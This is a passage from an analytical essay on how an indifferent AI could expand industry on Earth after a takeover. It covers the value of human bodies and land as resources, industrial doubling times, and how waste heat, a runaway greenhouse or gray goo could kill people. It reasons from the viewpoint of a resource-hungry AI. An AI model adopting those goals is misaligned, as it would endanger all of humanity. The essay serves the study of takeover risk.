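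Another Californian company, TransAstra (2026), is studying how to capture an asteroid of about 100 tonnes and move it near Earth, with a possible rendezvous in 2028 or 2029. It estimates that about 260 small asteroids are accessible and contain about a million tons of usable material. These claims come from the company's own press release. Even if they are right, Australia's iron mines dig up a million tons in about ten hours, and all human bodies together weigh about 400 times as much. The total is small because it covers only what the company thinks it could reach soon. Larger asteroids near Earth hold far more, and Eros alone weighs about 17,000 times as much as humanity.

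Launch prices have been rising. SpaceX raised the list price of a Falcon 9 flight from $70 million to $74 million, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX's Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites* (2026). The article also cites a report that a flight costs the company only $15 million. The price of launching a small satellite on a shared rocket rose from $5,000 per kilogram in 2019 to $7,000 in 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026). At $7,000 per kilogram, launching the 5-kg panel would cost $35,000, while an ordinary panel of the same size sells for a few tens of dollars.

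SpaceX hopes to change this with Starship, a much larger rocket that it wants to make fully reusable. Jacobs's *SpaceX files for record-breaking IPO with rockets, AI, and Mars ambitions* quotes an analyst who puts the goal at $185 per kilogram, a hundredth of NASA's historical average. At that rate, launching the panel would cost $925. New Space Economy cautions that Musk's figures refer to SpaceX's costs, not customers' prices, and that they remain unproven until the rocket flies often and SpaceX can reuse all of it. Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* reports that Starship carried its first paying cargo, 26 communications satellites, in the third quarter of 2026. Its booster exploded on a flight in November.

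Today's prices include wages, profits and the effect of the rocket shortage, so they are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would spend. They do show that present industry is far from being able to move large amounts of material.

Some AI companies already want to put their computers in space. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million solar-powered data-centre satellites, called Starmind. Two rival satellite operators and the American Astronomical Society had opposed the application (Los Angeles Times, *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*, 2026). Each satellite would generate up to 250 kilowatts and shed heat through liquid-filled radiators (New Atlas, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). A million of them would generate up to 250 gigawatts.

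SpaceX has until November 2033 to put the first one into operation. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's share prospectus planned the first launches for "as early as 2028", and Jacobs cites a target of 100 gigawatts of new orbital computing every year. With panels of 5 kg per square metre, the solar arrays for one year's target would weigh 1.8 million tonnes. That is about 900 times what SpaceX now launches in a year, and would take at least 12,000 Starship flights. Much lighter panels could reduce the number of flights, but they would still come from factories on Earth.

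### What human bodies are worth

For a machine starting on Earth, human bodies are nearby and can be reached without a rocket. But once the water has boiled off, an average body yields only as much energy as 11 litres of petrol. A heavy lorry burns that much in about 30 km, so collecting people one at a time from scattered villages would waste energy, although collecting them in a crowded city might not. People could also flee, which would make them harder to collect. A power station could turn the energy from one body into about 120 million joules of electricity, which one square metre of solar panel in a desert produces in 26 days.

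The materials in human bodies have little value as a resource. All human bodies together contain about 24,000 tonnes of iron, which the world's steelworks use in six or seven minutes. Phosphorus is scarcer, but in about seven weeks mines produce as much as all human bodies contain. The carbon dioxide in the air holds nearly 15,000 times as much carbon as people do.

Soares suggested that a body might be worth more as parts than as fuel. He argued that people haven't taken all the cows apart partly because they can't yet reassemble the parts into anything more useful than a cow. A superintelligence could have that skill, but if it can build whatever it likes from carbon, hydrogen and oxygen, it can get them from air and seawater without facing human resistance. A body would have special value only if it contained something that can't be found elsewhere, such as the information in a brain,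 and a superintelligence interested in that might prefer to keep the person alive.

The things people own and occupy would be far more useful to a machine than human bodies. Existing power stations generate as much energy in 12 days as all human bodies contain. Buildings, roads and machines weigh roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes by a common estimate, nearly 3,000 times as much as the people who use them, and much of the metal in them is already refined. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres. If a machine covered all of that land in solar panels, within 40 minutes they would generate as much energy as all human bodies contain.

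A machine could also take the land without killing the people who live on it. Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes an AI that destroys the biosphere but keeps humans alive in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving Earth. Without a shelter, people who lost their farmland would starve, even if no machine had any use for their bodies.

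## How fast automated industry could grow

A few automated factories would take up little farmland. People would lose the land that feeds them only if the factories multiplied, and how soon that happened would depend on their growth rate.

Industry that can copy itself grows exponentially. Suppose a set of mines, power stations, factories and robots can build a second set in a year. Each set can then build another, which makes four after two years and 1,024 after ten. With a doubling time *T*, capacity grows over a time *t* by a factor of

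2^(t/T),

so thousandfold growth takes ten years if *T* is a year and ten weeks if it is a week.

Today's economy can't grow like this because nobody can manufacture workers to run additional machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans do.) If robots did all the work, including building more robots and factories, nearly all output could go into new capacity. Growth would then accelerate, a process called an industrial explosion. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating only research might not.

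### Three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect industrial growth to come in three stages: human workers directed by AI, then fully automated robot factories, then nanotechnology. The research organisation Forethought, which published it, labels it a rough research note.

While people still do the manual work, AI could watch them through phone cameras and tell them what to do next. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that office workers switching to manual jobs would double the workforce. These factors multiply to 12, which they round to 10. David Manheim objected that the best workers may be much further above the average than Davidson and Hadshar assume. Another reader doubted that so many office workers would take up manual labour. But a tenfold gain is a little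 over three doublings, so an error here would make little difference in the long run.

Once robots can do every physical job, Davidson and Hadshar expect the whole industrial system to copy itself about once a year. They think nanotechnology could shorten that time to days or weeks.

### Where the one-year estimate comes from

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that automated industry could double in size in about a year. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and machines they owned. If they spent all of that value on more buildings and machines, they would double what they owned in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, but factories also take time to build, so Davidson and Hadshar's estimate from this method is a year or less.

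The other way to estimate growth is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would earn $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories, whose cost is spread over about ten years. An industry that doubles every two years has to recover that cost in two, which makes the factory's share of each robot's cost five times as large. Building factories faster would cost even more. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheaper AI engineering shortens it to about one.

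Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time. They put it "on the order of a year" in their main text, but at "a few years" at the end of their appendix. Growth that would take a decade at one year per doubling would take three decades at three years per doubling.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) provides a better-grounded estimate. Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if robots replaced every worker and all output went into growth. After allowing for robots, computers, costlier mining and construction delays, he estimated that the number of factories would double every 1.2 years if they ran day and night with realistic stops for maintenance, or every nine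 months if they never stopped.

Binder also calculates slower rates for an economy that supplies people with goods, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to supply them. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another reader compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet with some unimportant native animals. The factories could multiply whether or not the animals wanted the products, and if the animals lived on top of something useful, the builder could trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them.

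The estimates are not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting that they compare factories' output with their cost. The estimates are also for an industry that already has the right mix of machines. Starting from today, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and to double again in two more. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. For an AI that has already taken over and wants to expand, the possible growth rate matters more than the likelihood of an explosion.

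### Robots and factories now

Humanoid robot production is still tiny. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, put it at perhaps 10,000 a year, at about $100,000 each. Prices have begun to fall. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized model for about $13,500, and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But the robots can't yet do the work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, even the most successful companies have put only a handful into carefully controlled trials.

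Parts may not be the main obstacle to building humanoid robots at first. According to IEEE Spectrum, a humanoid uses roughly four industrial robot arms' worth of components. Factories installed about 500,000 arms in 2023, and the same parts would make 125,000 humanoids a year. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* is more cautious, because suppliers of many of the most critical components are still at an early stage of large-scale production. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also stress that robots, unlike software, are physical objects.

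The world's stock of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double, while the stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. So doubling all industry every year would be much faster than anything on record, but robots would not have to build individual factories faster than the quickest human crews.

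### Learning curves

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can produce twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Todd takes a 20% fall in cost for each doubling of production as a middle estimate. Costs then halve after

ln 2 ÷ ln(1/0.8) ≈ 3.1 doublings.

Davidson and Hadshar use the same figure for the whole economy and guess between one and five doublings for robots. Their most extreme case is computer chips, at 0.2 doublings, but that figure comes from a study based on research spending instead of units made. A reader who counted units got about two doublings, close to the figures for the other industries.

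To see how far such learning could go, Davidson and Hadshar work out how many robots Earth could power. They take 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet and assume robots as efficient as human bodies:

2 × 10¹⁷ W × 5% = 10¹⁶ W,

10¹⁶ W ÷ 100 W = 10¹⁴ robots.

That is about two robots for every three square metres of dry land. Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote, so reaching the limit means growing a billionfold. If every thousandfold increase cut the doubling time tenfold, it would fall from a year to about nine hours. Their cautious version gives a few days, and their most aggressive one gives less than a second, which works out at about a thirtieth of a second.

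The weakest assumption is that one learning curve holds across all nine orders of magnitude. Solar panels have followed a fairly steady curve over about six, so nine is not absurd for a single new product. But a robot industry also needs mines, steelworks and power stations, which have already had a century or more to improve. Binder notes that the best ironworks and aluminium smelters use only about twice the minimum energy chemistry allows. That ratio has barely changed in decades. Factories could still use less metal in each machine, but they can't keep halving the energy needed to make a kilogram of metal.

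A fairer starting point is the energy that all of human industry uses, about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Growing from there to 10¹⁶ watts takes nine doublings. If costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time falls eightfold, from a year to about 46 days. Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five doublings per halving gives a final doubling time between 17 hours and 15 weeks. They acknowledge that other equipment could hold robots back, but this limit matters much more than their brief caveat suggests.

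The figure of 100 watts per robot is also optimistic. Binder allows about 1,000 watts for the body alone, and civilisation today uses about 2,500 watts per person, including industry. At 2,500 watts per robot, Earth could power about 4 × 10¹² robots on the same sunlight, which is 25 times fewer but still about 500 for every living person.

### Fruit flies, rats and duckweed

Davidson and Hadshar also use biology to estimate the fastest possible growth. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build complex machinery. In good conditions, fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and both animals have brains that control complicated behaviour. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat a doubling time of days or weeks as the upper limit on how fast robot numbers could grow.

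*The Industrial Explosion* treats the growth rate of animals as an upper bound on how fast automated industry could grow. One reader argued that this is backwards, because evolution doesn't find the best possible design and a superintelligence could probably build something that grows faster than an animal. That is a fair objection to calling it an upper bound, but the comparison also favors machines in one respect, since a rat eats grain that a plant has already made, while a factory has to start from rock.

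Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better comparison because it makes itself from air, water, minerals and sunlight. It can double in about two days, which shows that a solar-powered system can reproduce in days rather than months. But unlike automated industry, duckweed doesn't have to produce copper wire or computer chips.

### How many doublings it would take

The table starts from the 2 × 10¹³ watts that industry uses today and assumes a constant doubling time.

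| Power reached | Watts | Doublings | One year each | One month each | One week each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 8 | 8 years | 8 months | 8 weeks |
| A thousand times today's use | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10 | 10 years | 10 months | 10 weeks |
| All the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 13 | 13 years | 13 months | 3 months |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 44 | 44 years | 3 years 8 months | 10 months |

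Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a similar total. It estimates room for about 3,000-fold growth with solar power on Earth and another billionfold in the rest of the solar system, or about 41 doublings altogether.

Industry would reach Earth's limit after less than a third of the doublings it would need to match the Sun's power output. If it doubled every year, its power use would grow from 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs to 100% in under seven years. Nearly all that power would become heat, which Earth would have to shed. Solar panels on the ground could not supply that much power, so the last few doublings on Earth would need fusion or power from space.

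If the doubling time starts at a year and halves with every three doublings, the first 13 doublings take 4.6 years instead of 13. The remaining 31 would then take less than three months. This can't be right, because the trip from Earth to Mercury alone takes about three and a half months on the most fuel-efficient route. The one-week column has a similar problem beyond Earth. Factories on Mercury could double every week using local materials, but not if each doubling required new parts from Earth.

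### What could slow growth down

One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that robot factories would need energy and raw materials to build more factories, and that the prices of both would soar. Binder's calculations suggest that metals are a small problem. The growth rate would fall by less than 3% if mines needed two or three times as much equipment to extract copper, nickel, lead and zinc from poorer ore, and about one and a half times as much for iron. Oil is a bigger problem, because making the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching everything to solar power and batteries would lengthen Binder's doubling time from about 10 months to 18, before accounting for construction delays. His scenario leaves coal in the ground partly because of the climate, which an indifferent AI might ignore.

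Solar power slows growth because today's large solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system for rapid growth. Its panels are plastic films weighing 100 grams per square metre, which machines would unroll across the ground and replace after a year. The whole system, including batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Once he includes the factories that make it, its capacity could double every 16 days.

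This design uses known physics, but some of its parts don't exist as commercial products. The batteries need a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests, far short of the 8,760 hours in a year. The light-absorbing layers contain iodine and caesium, and known reserves of these would run out after two or three doublings of world power, though seawater holds more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. The 16-day figure also applies only to energy. Binder thinks production of robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up because their supply chains are longer.

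Chip factories are the most disputed of these. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected the main difficulty to be doubling the output of advanced chips every year, because the industry is so complex. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed, and that builders can make up for long delays by starting more factories at once. Another reader suggested using older kinds of chip, which are easier to make. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that even AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed might not make chip production grow much faster over a decade. That scenario leaves out robots, so it applies best to the years before full automation. Binder assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain, and concedes that growth could slow sharply if AI needed a thousand times more.

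Some waiting is unavoidable. Concrete has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory has to be adjusted until most of its chips work. Binder uses a simple model to show why this becomes more important as growth speeds up. If existing machines make new ones at a yearly rate *a*, and each new machine waits a time *τ* before starting work, the growth rate *g* satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ),

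and the doubling time is 0.69/*g*. Suppose machines can make their own equivalent in a year and each then waits a year. The doubling time is about 15 months. If machines become ten times as productive but the wait stays the same, it falls only to about five months. Without the wait, it would be 25 days.

Experiments cause the same kind of delay. Better computers can predict how a new panel will age, but someone still has to leave a few outdoors to check the prediction. A superintelligence would still need some rounds of testing, but fewer, because it could learn more from each test and run thousands at once.

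People could also slow growth by law. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a forum post about the economist's views, argues that regulation, law and social resistance hold back some of the largest industries more than technology does. Binder doubts that rules could stop an industrial explosion, because a country that allowed it would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Human laws would no longer restrain an AI after a takeover, but strict limits beforehand would leave it with fewer factories to start from.

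### Nanotechnology

Small machines can work faster than large ones because their parts have less distance to travel. One reader of the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a workshop with machines a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, then build full-sized machines once it had enough small ones. Nanotechnology is the extreme case, with machines that assemble products from individual molecules.

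Several readers of *The Industrial Explosion* thought a superintelligence might skip humanoid robots and go straight to nanotechnology. One suspected it would need only a single laboratory and a few days. If so, most estimates based on present-day factories would be irrelevant. But nobody has shown how to do this in a few days, and a laboratory would have to make and test the first working parts with much cruder tools.

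Scientists have disagreed for decades about whether general-purpose molecular assemblers are possible. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed them in the 1980s. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that their "fingers" would be too thick for such small spaces and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that the ribosomes in living cells already build proteins one piece at a time. Cells do prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, but they work in water and with a limited range of materials. In 2006 a review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, efficiency or error rate of Drexler's kind of manufacturing. The dispute is therefore partly about speed, which matters here because a slow assembler would not help an AI that needed to expand quickly.

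Another reader suggested engineered animals as an easier route. A fruit fly population can double its total weight in one to three days, and insects rebuild their bodies when they turn from larvae into adults. A superintelligence might breed vast numbers of small creatures and combine them into larger ones that build ordinary factories. This route doesn't depend on molecular machines being possible, but the creatures would need huge amounts of food, and nobody has merged insects into a larger working animal.

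Even successful nanotechnology would face some of the same limits as Binder's plastic panels. He calculates that if it had to store power overnight and send it across a continent, energy production would still take weeks to double because of the batteries and cables needed. It could double in several days only if the nanotechnology did everything locally. The table's one-week column therefore probably depends on nanotechnology or something equally new, but the one-month column may not, provided that chip and robot factories can keep up with the panels.

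## How industrial growth could make Earth too hot for people

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whether it smelts iron, runs a computer or moves a lorry. Today this waste heat hardly affects the global climate. Ten doublings of industry would make it about a thousand times greater, and automated factories might grow that much in ten years or less. The heat could then kill people even if the machines had no use for their land.

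### How a planet sheds heat

A planet can lose heat to space only by radiating it, mostly as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre radiates:

j = σT⁴,

where *T* is now the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. A surface twice as hot radiates sixteen times as much. A planet that gains more heat than it loses therefore warms until the two match.

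Of the 340 watts of sunlight that reach an average square metre of Earth, the planet reflects about 100 and absorbs 240. Setting *j* to 240 gives a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C. The actual average at the ground is about 288 K, or 15 °C. The greenhouse effect causes the difference. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of the infrared light from the ground and send part of it back down, so the ground has to be warmer before 240 watts can escape to space.

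Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add waste heat to this balance. If the greenhouse effect keeps its present strength, *q* watts of waste heat per square metre warm the ground by

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + q/240)^(1/4) − 1].

Waste heat worldwide is now an estimated 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7, nearly 70 times as much. Waste heat matters more in places that use a lot of energy. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe, which is up to 40% of the local effect of carbon dioxide.

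### A thousand times today's energy use

In an online discussion of whether advanced AIs might boil the oceans, one participant worked out what a thousandfold rise in energy use would do. Humanity used about 19 trillion watts in 2023. Spread over Earth's surface, a thousand times as much is

1.9 × 10¹⁶ W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 37 W/m².

The participant left out the greenhouse effect and found that Earth would warm by about 10 °C, from 254 K to 264 K. Balbi and Lingam's formula, which includes the greenhouse effect, gives a rise of 10.5 °C.

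Neither figure includes feedbacks, the further changes that warming sets off. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea. Without feedbacks, each extra watt per square metre warms Earth by about 0.3 °C. Hansen, Sato and colleagues, in *Global warming in the pipeline*, estimate 1.2 °C once the faster feedbacks have acted, though many climate scientists prefer a value nearer 0.75 °C. At 37 extra watts per square metre, these two values give 28 to 44 °C of warming. Such a large extrapolation is unreliable, but the per-watt estimates are a fair guide to the first few degrees.

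Balbi and Lingam cite a modelling study in which a rapid warming of about 6 °C was enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. They also cite work suggesting that 10 to 12 °C would make large parts of Earth too hot for people and other mammals. The table shows how far industry's energy use would have to rise from 2 × 10¹³ watts to cause this much warming.

| Warming | Energy use without feedbacks | Energy use with Hansen and colleagues' estimate |
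|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 520 times today's (9 doublings) | 130 times today's (7 doublings) |
| 12 °C | 1,100 times today's (10 doublings) | 260 times today's (8 doublings) |

The fourfold disagreement about feedbacks changes the answer by only two doublings. If industry doubled every year, that would be two years.

Warming would lag behind the growth in energy use because water takes a long time to heat. At 37 watts per square metre, waste heat would need about two and a half years to warm the top 100 metres of the sea by 10 °C, and most of a century to warm the whole ocean by as much. The air alone would take about a month if none of the heat went elsewhere. The land would therefore probably become dangerous within a few years, while the deep sea was still cold. An industry that doubled every month could reach a level of energy use that would eventually kill people well before temperatures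 had risen noticeably.

### Waste heat under ordinary growth

Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko, who warned in 1969 that waste heat from human activity would rival sunlight in less than two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the same rate.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson revived the idea in 2008. He calculated that waste heat would warm Earth by at least 3 °C in roughly 300 years, even if people stopped adding greenhouse gases, according to a Boston Globe article reposted by Common Dreams (2009). A blog post, *limits to clean energy* (2008), reports that he also calculated a rise of 10 °C in about 450 years, with growth of 1% a year. But steady 1% growth would multiply energy use by only 88 in 450 years, which adds about 1 °C before feedbacks and 4 °C on Hansen and colleagues' estimate. Reaching 10 °C would require faster growth for part of that time, for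 example while poorer countries catch up with richer ones.

His critics mostly accepted the physics but doubted the forecast. One told the Globe that energy use might level off and that machines would probably become more efficient. Both are reasonable to expect of people, who want only so much heating and travel, but they are less reassuring about an AI that always has a use for more energy. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible would run efficient machines and still use every joule it could get.

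Balbi and Lingam find that 1% annual growth in energy use would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of its industrial age. Ignoring climate feedbacks, Earth would reach their 6 °C warming threshold in about 630 years if energy use grew 1% a year from today's level, or in nine years if it doubled every year.

Zhu and Zhu (2026) apply the argument to AI in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, and expect heat to become the main constraint on AI's growth within decades. But their preprint is conceptual and never gives a value for the most heat Earth can shed, so it can't show how near the limit is. The figures above also don't support their claim that Earth is already shedding heat at close to its maximum capacity, since even 1 °C of warming from waste heat would take 20 to 85 times today's energy use, depending on feedbacks.

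### Which power sources add heat

Coal, oil, gas, fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all the energy they produce adds heat to Earth. Power beamed down from collectors in space also adds heat, because that sunlight would have missed Earth. A commenter on *limits to clean energy* notes that Chaisson refused to count space collectors as renewable for this reason.

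Solar panels on the ground mostly use light that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on a desert that reflects 30 watts. A panel that reflects 5 watts absorbs 25 more than the sand did. If it turns 20 watts into electricity, that electricity also ends up as heat, so Earth gains 25 watts of heat in total for 20 watts of useful power. A nuclear power station would release about 60 watts of heat to supply the same electricity. On the open sea, which reflects about 6% of the light, the panel would add almost no heat.

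Balbi and Lingam's own estimate for solar power is lower, at no more than 0.3 watts of extra heat per watt of power, because they assume panels that convert all the light they absorb. More efficient panels would bring the extra heat from solar farms in real deserts closer to that figure.

Clouds and air reflect most of the sunlight that Earth sends back to space, so covering the whole surface with black panels would not make the planet completely black. The surface reflects only about 23 watts per square metre, by the usual estimates. Absorbing all of that would warm Earth by nearly 7 °C before counting climate feedbacks, but by then the panels would already cover all farmland.

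An AI that relied on ground-based solar power would threaten people mainly by taking land. Severe overheating would become likely once the AI used fusion or brought in power from space, which it would need to do for the last few doublings of industrial growth on Earth.

### The runaway greenhouse

There is a limit to how much heat a planet with oceans can shed. As the sea warms, the air fills with water vapour until infrared light can escape to space only from the upper layers. The temperature of those layers hardly changes however hot the ground becomes, so the planet can't shed any more heat by warming up. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, put the limit at about 282 watts per square metre when the air is saturated with water. If the planet absorbs more than that, it can't stop warming until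 the oceans have evaporated and the ground is hot enough to glow.

Scientists developed this theory to study how sunlight heats planets such as Earth and Venus, but it also applies to heat from factories. In *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, Kane and Miles (2026) study planets heated from the inside by the pull of their stars, and they add that heat to the sunlight when they test for a runaway. They put the threshold at 295 watts per square metre. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) lists two other thresholds, 293 from Kopparapu and colleagues in 2013 and 276 from Selsis and colleagues in 2023.

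A thousandfold rise in energy use would bring the total to 240 + 37 = 277 watts per square metre, just above the lowest of these limits and just below the others. If energy use then doubled, the total would exceed all of them.

These limits come from models that treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. Leconte and colleagues built a three-dimensional model, in which dry air sinks over the subtropics and lets more heat escape than saturated air would. In their model, the runaway begins only when average sunlight reaches 375 watts per square metre, compared with 341 today. At its present reflectivity, Earth would absorb only about 24 of those extra 34 watts, and melting ice and other changes would add the rest of the heat needed for a runaway. Industry would produce 24 watts per square metre at about 600 times today's energy use. This conversion is rough because factories wouldn't heat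 the same places as the Sun.

*Dependence of the onset of the runaway greenhouse effect* (2018) finds that a planet with less of its surface wet can take more heat before a runaway greenhouse effect begins, though Earth has too much water to benefit much. In Leconte and colleagues' model, clouds rose higher and trapped more heat than they kept out, whereas many researchers had expected thicker clouds to help by reflecting sunlight.

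Greenhouse gases alone probably couldn't start a runaway greenhouse effect. Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain that carbon dioxide warms the ground without changing how much energy the planet has to lose. Waste heat adds to that amount, so a large enough industry could push it past the limit of what the planet can radiate to space, which burning coal would not do.

### How long it would take to boil the oceans

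Most of the ocean is at about 4 °C. Heating a kilogram of seawater from there to 100 °C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 million. For all the oceans,

1.4 × 10²¹ kg × 2.7 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ J.

The growing weight of steam would raise the boiling point, but the total would stay about the same. The table assumes none of the industrial heat escapes. Its last column shows how hot Earth would have to be, without a greenhouse effect, to radiate both the industrial heat and the energy it absorbs from sunlight.

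| Power used on Earth | Compared with today | Time to boil the oceans | Temperature needed to shed the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ W | 5,000 times | 1,300 years | 23 °C |
| 10¹⁸ W | 50,000 times | 130 years | 170 °C |
| 10²⁰ W | 5 million times | 15 months | 1,090 °C |

At 10¹⁷ watts, some heat would escape through the steam, and boiling the oceans away would take about 1,600 years. At the higher powers, the escaping heat would make little difference until the oceans were gone.

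Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the oceans. Fossil fuels and living things together hold perhaps a ten-thousandth of what is needed.

An AI would also have reason to avoid the last row. Aluminium melts at 660 °C and ordinary computer chips fail at far lower temperatures, so an industry using 10²⁰ watts at ground level would destroy its own equipment unless it could send the heat somewhere else. An AI could physically boil the oceans, but only if it kept increasing its power use on Earth for decades or centuries when it could be building in space.

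### Heat and failed harvests

Heat would kill people long before the sea boiled. The body can lose heat only to cooler surroundings or by sweating into air dry enough to absorb the sweat. When the air is saturated and hotter than about 35 °C, neither works, and even a healthy person dies within hours. After 12 °C of warming, such conditions would be common in places where billions of people now live.

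The food supply would fail too. Wheat and maize yields typically fall by about 6 or 7% for each degree of warming, which adds up to more than a third at 6 °C, and the losses grow faster once temperatures pass what the plants can stand. The world's stored grain would last only months. Farmers could move north, but they couldn't clear the forests, build roads and improve the thin soils there within a few years.

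Warming of 6 or even 12 °C would not necessarily kill everyone, since small groups might survive near the poles, on high mountains or in cooled buildings. Heat alone would probably cause human extinction only if temperatures rose by several tens of degrees. A thousandfold rise in energy use might cause that much warming if feedbacks are strong, and a runaway greenhouse effect certainly would.

Warming that would kill most people would barely affect machines. A power station can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work. If its hot side is at 900 K, a 12 °C rise in outside temperature, from 288 to 300 K, lowers that limit from 68% to 67%. Computer chips routinely run at 60 °C or more. An indifferent AI would therefore have little reason to stop at 12 °C of warming, even if it wanted to keep Earth cool enough for its own equipment.

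### Nanomachines that eat the biosphere

Waste heat also limits how fast nanotechnology could consume living things. In the "gray goo" scenario, microscopic machines break down plants and animals to make copies of themselves. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, calculated that if one machine could copy itself in 100 seconds and food was always within reach, its descendants would consume the biosphere in about two hours.

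But Freitas expected such machines to give off about 100 million joules for each kilogram they built. Within two hours, that heat would burn up the material they fed on. He therefore used the Stefan–Boltzmann law to find the shortest time in which the machines could complete their last doubling without heating Earth beyond a chosen temperature.

| Warming that the machines allow | Shortest time for the last doubling |
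|---|---|
| 4 °C | about 20 months |
| 19 °C | 4 months |
| To the boiling point of water | 12 days |

Freitas says the whole process would take 20 months at 4 °C. But by his own reasoning, the doublings slowed by heat would together take about twice as long as the last doubling, or more than three years. He also assumed twice as much living carbon as Bar-On and colleagues later counted, and using their lower figure brings the total back to about 20 months.

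He chose 4 °C because he thought governments would notice that much warming and have time to respond. Readers on mailing lists disputed this within weeks. One wrote that the 20-month scenario made no sense and that faster-growing, hotter machines were more plausible. Another suggested scattering dormant machines around the world before any started to grow, so that they could multiply greatly before the average temperature changed. Peter McCluskey questioned whether the heat would have to slow the machines at all.

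After an AI takeover, nobody would be left to detect and stop the machines, so only the physical limit would constrain their speed. They could finish within weeks if they tolerated near-boiling temperatures. Machines that wasted a thousandth as much energy could finish in under an hour, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

Heat makes Earth dangerous when it is released faster than air and water can carry it away. The total amount is less of a problem. Burning every living thing on Earth, for example, would warm the oceans by no more than about a hundredth of a degree if the heat spread evenly through them.

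Nanomachines would keep producing heat after they had finished consuming material. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Freitas (1999) uses Earth's heat balance to set an upper limit on the total mass of nanorobots that could operate at once. His designs need between 10⁵ and 10⁹ watts per cubic metre. In the middle of that range, a cubic kilometre of working machines would give off 10¹⁶ watts, or 500 times what humanity uses now.

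### Greenhouse gases, poisons and oxygen

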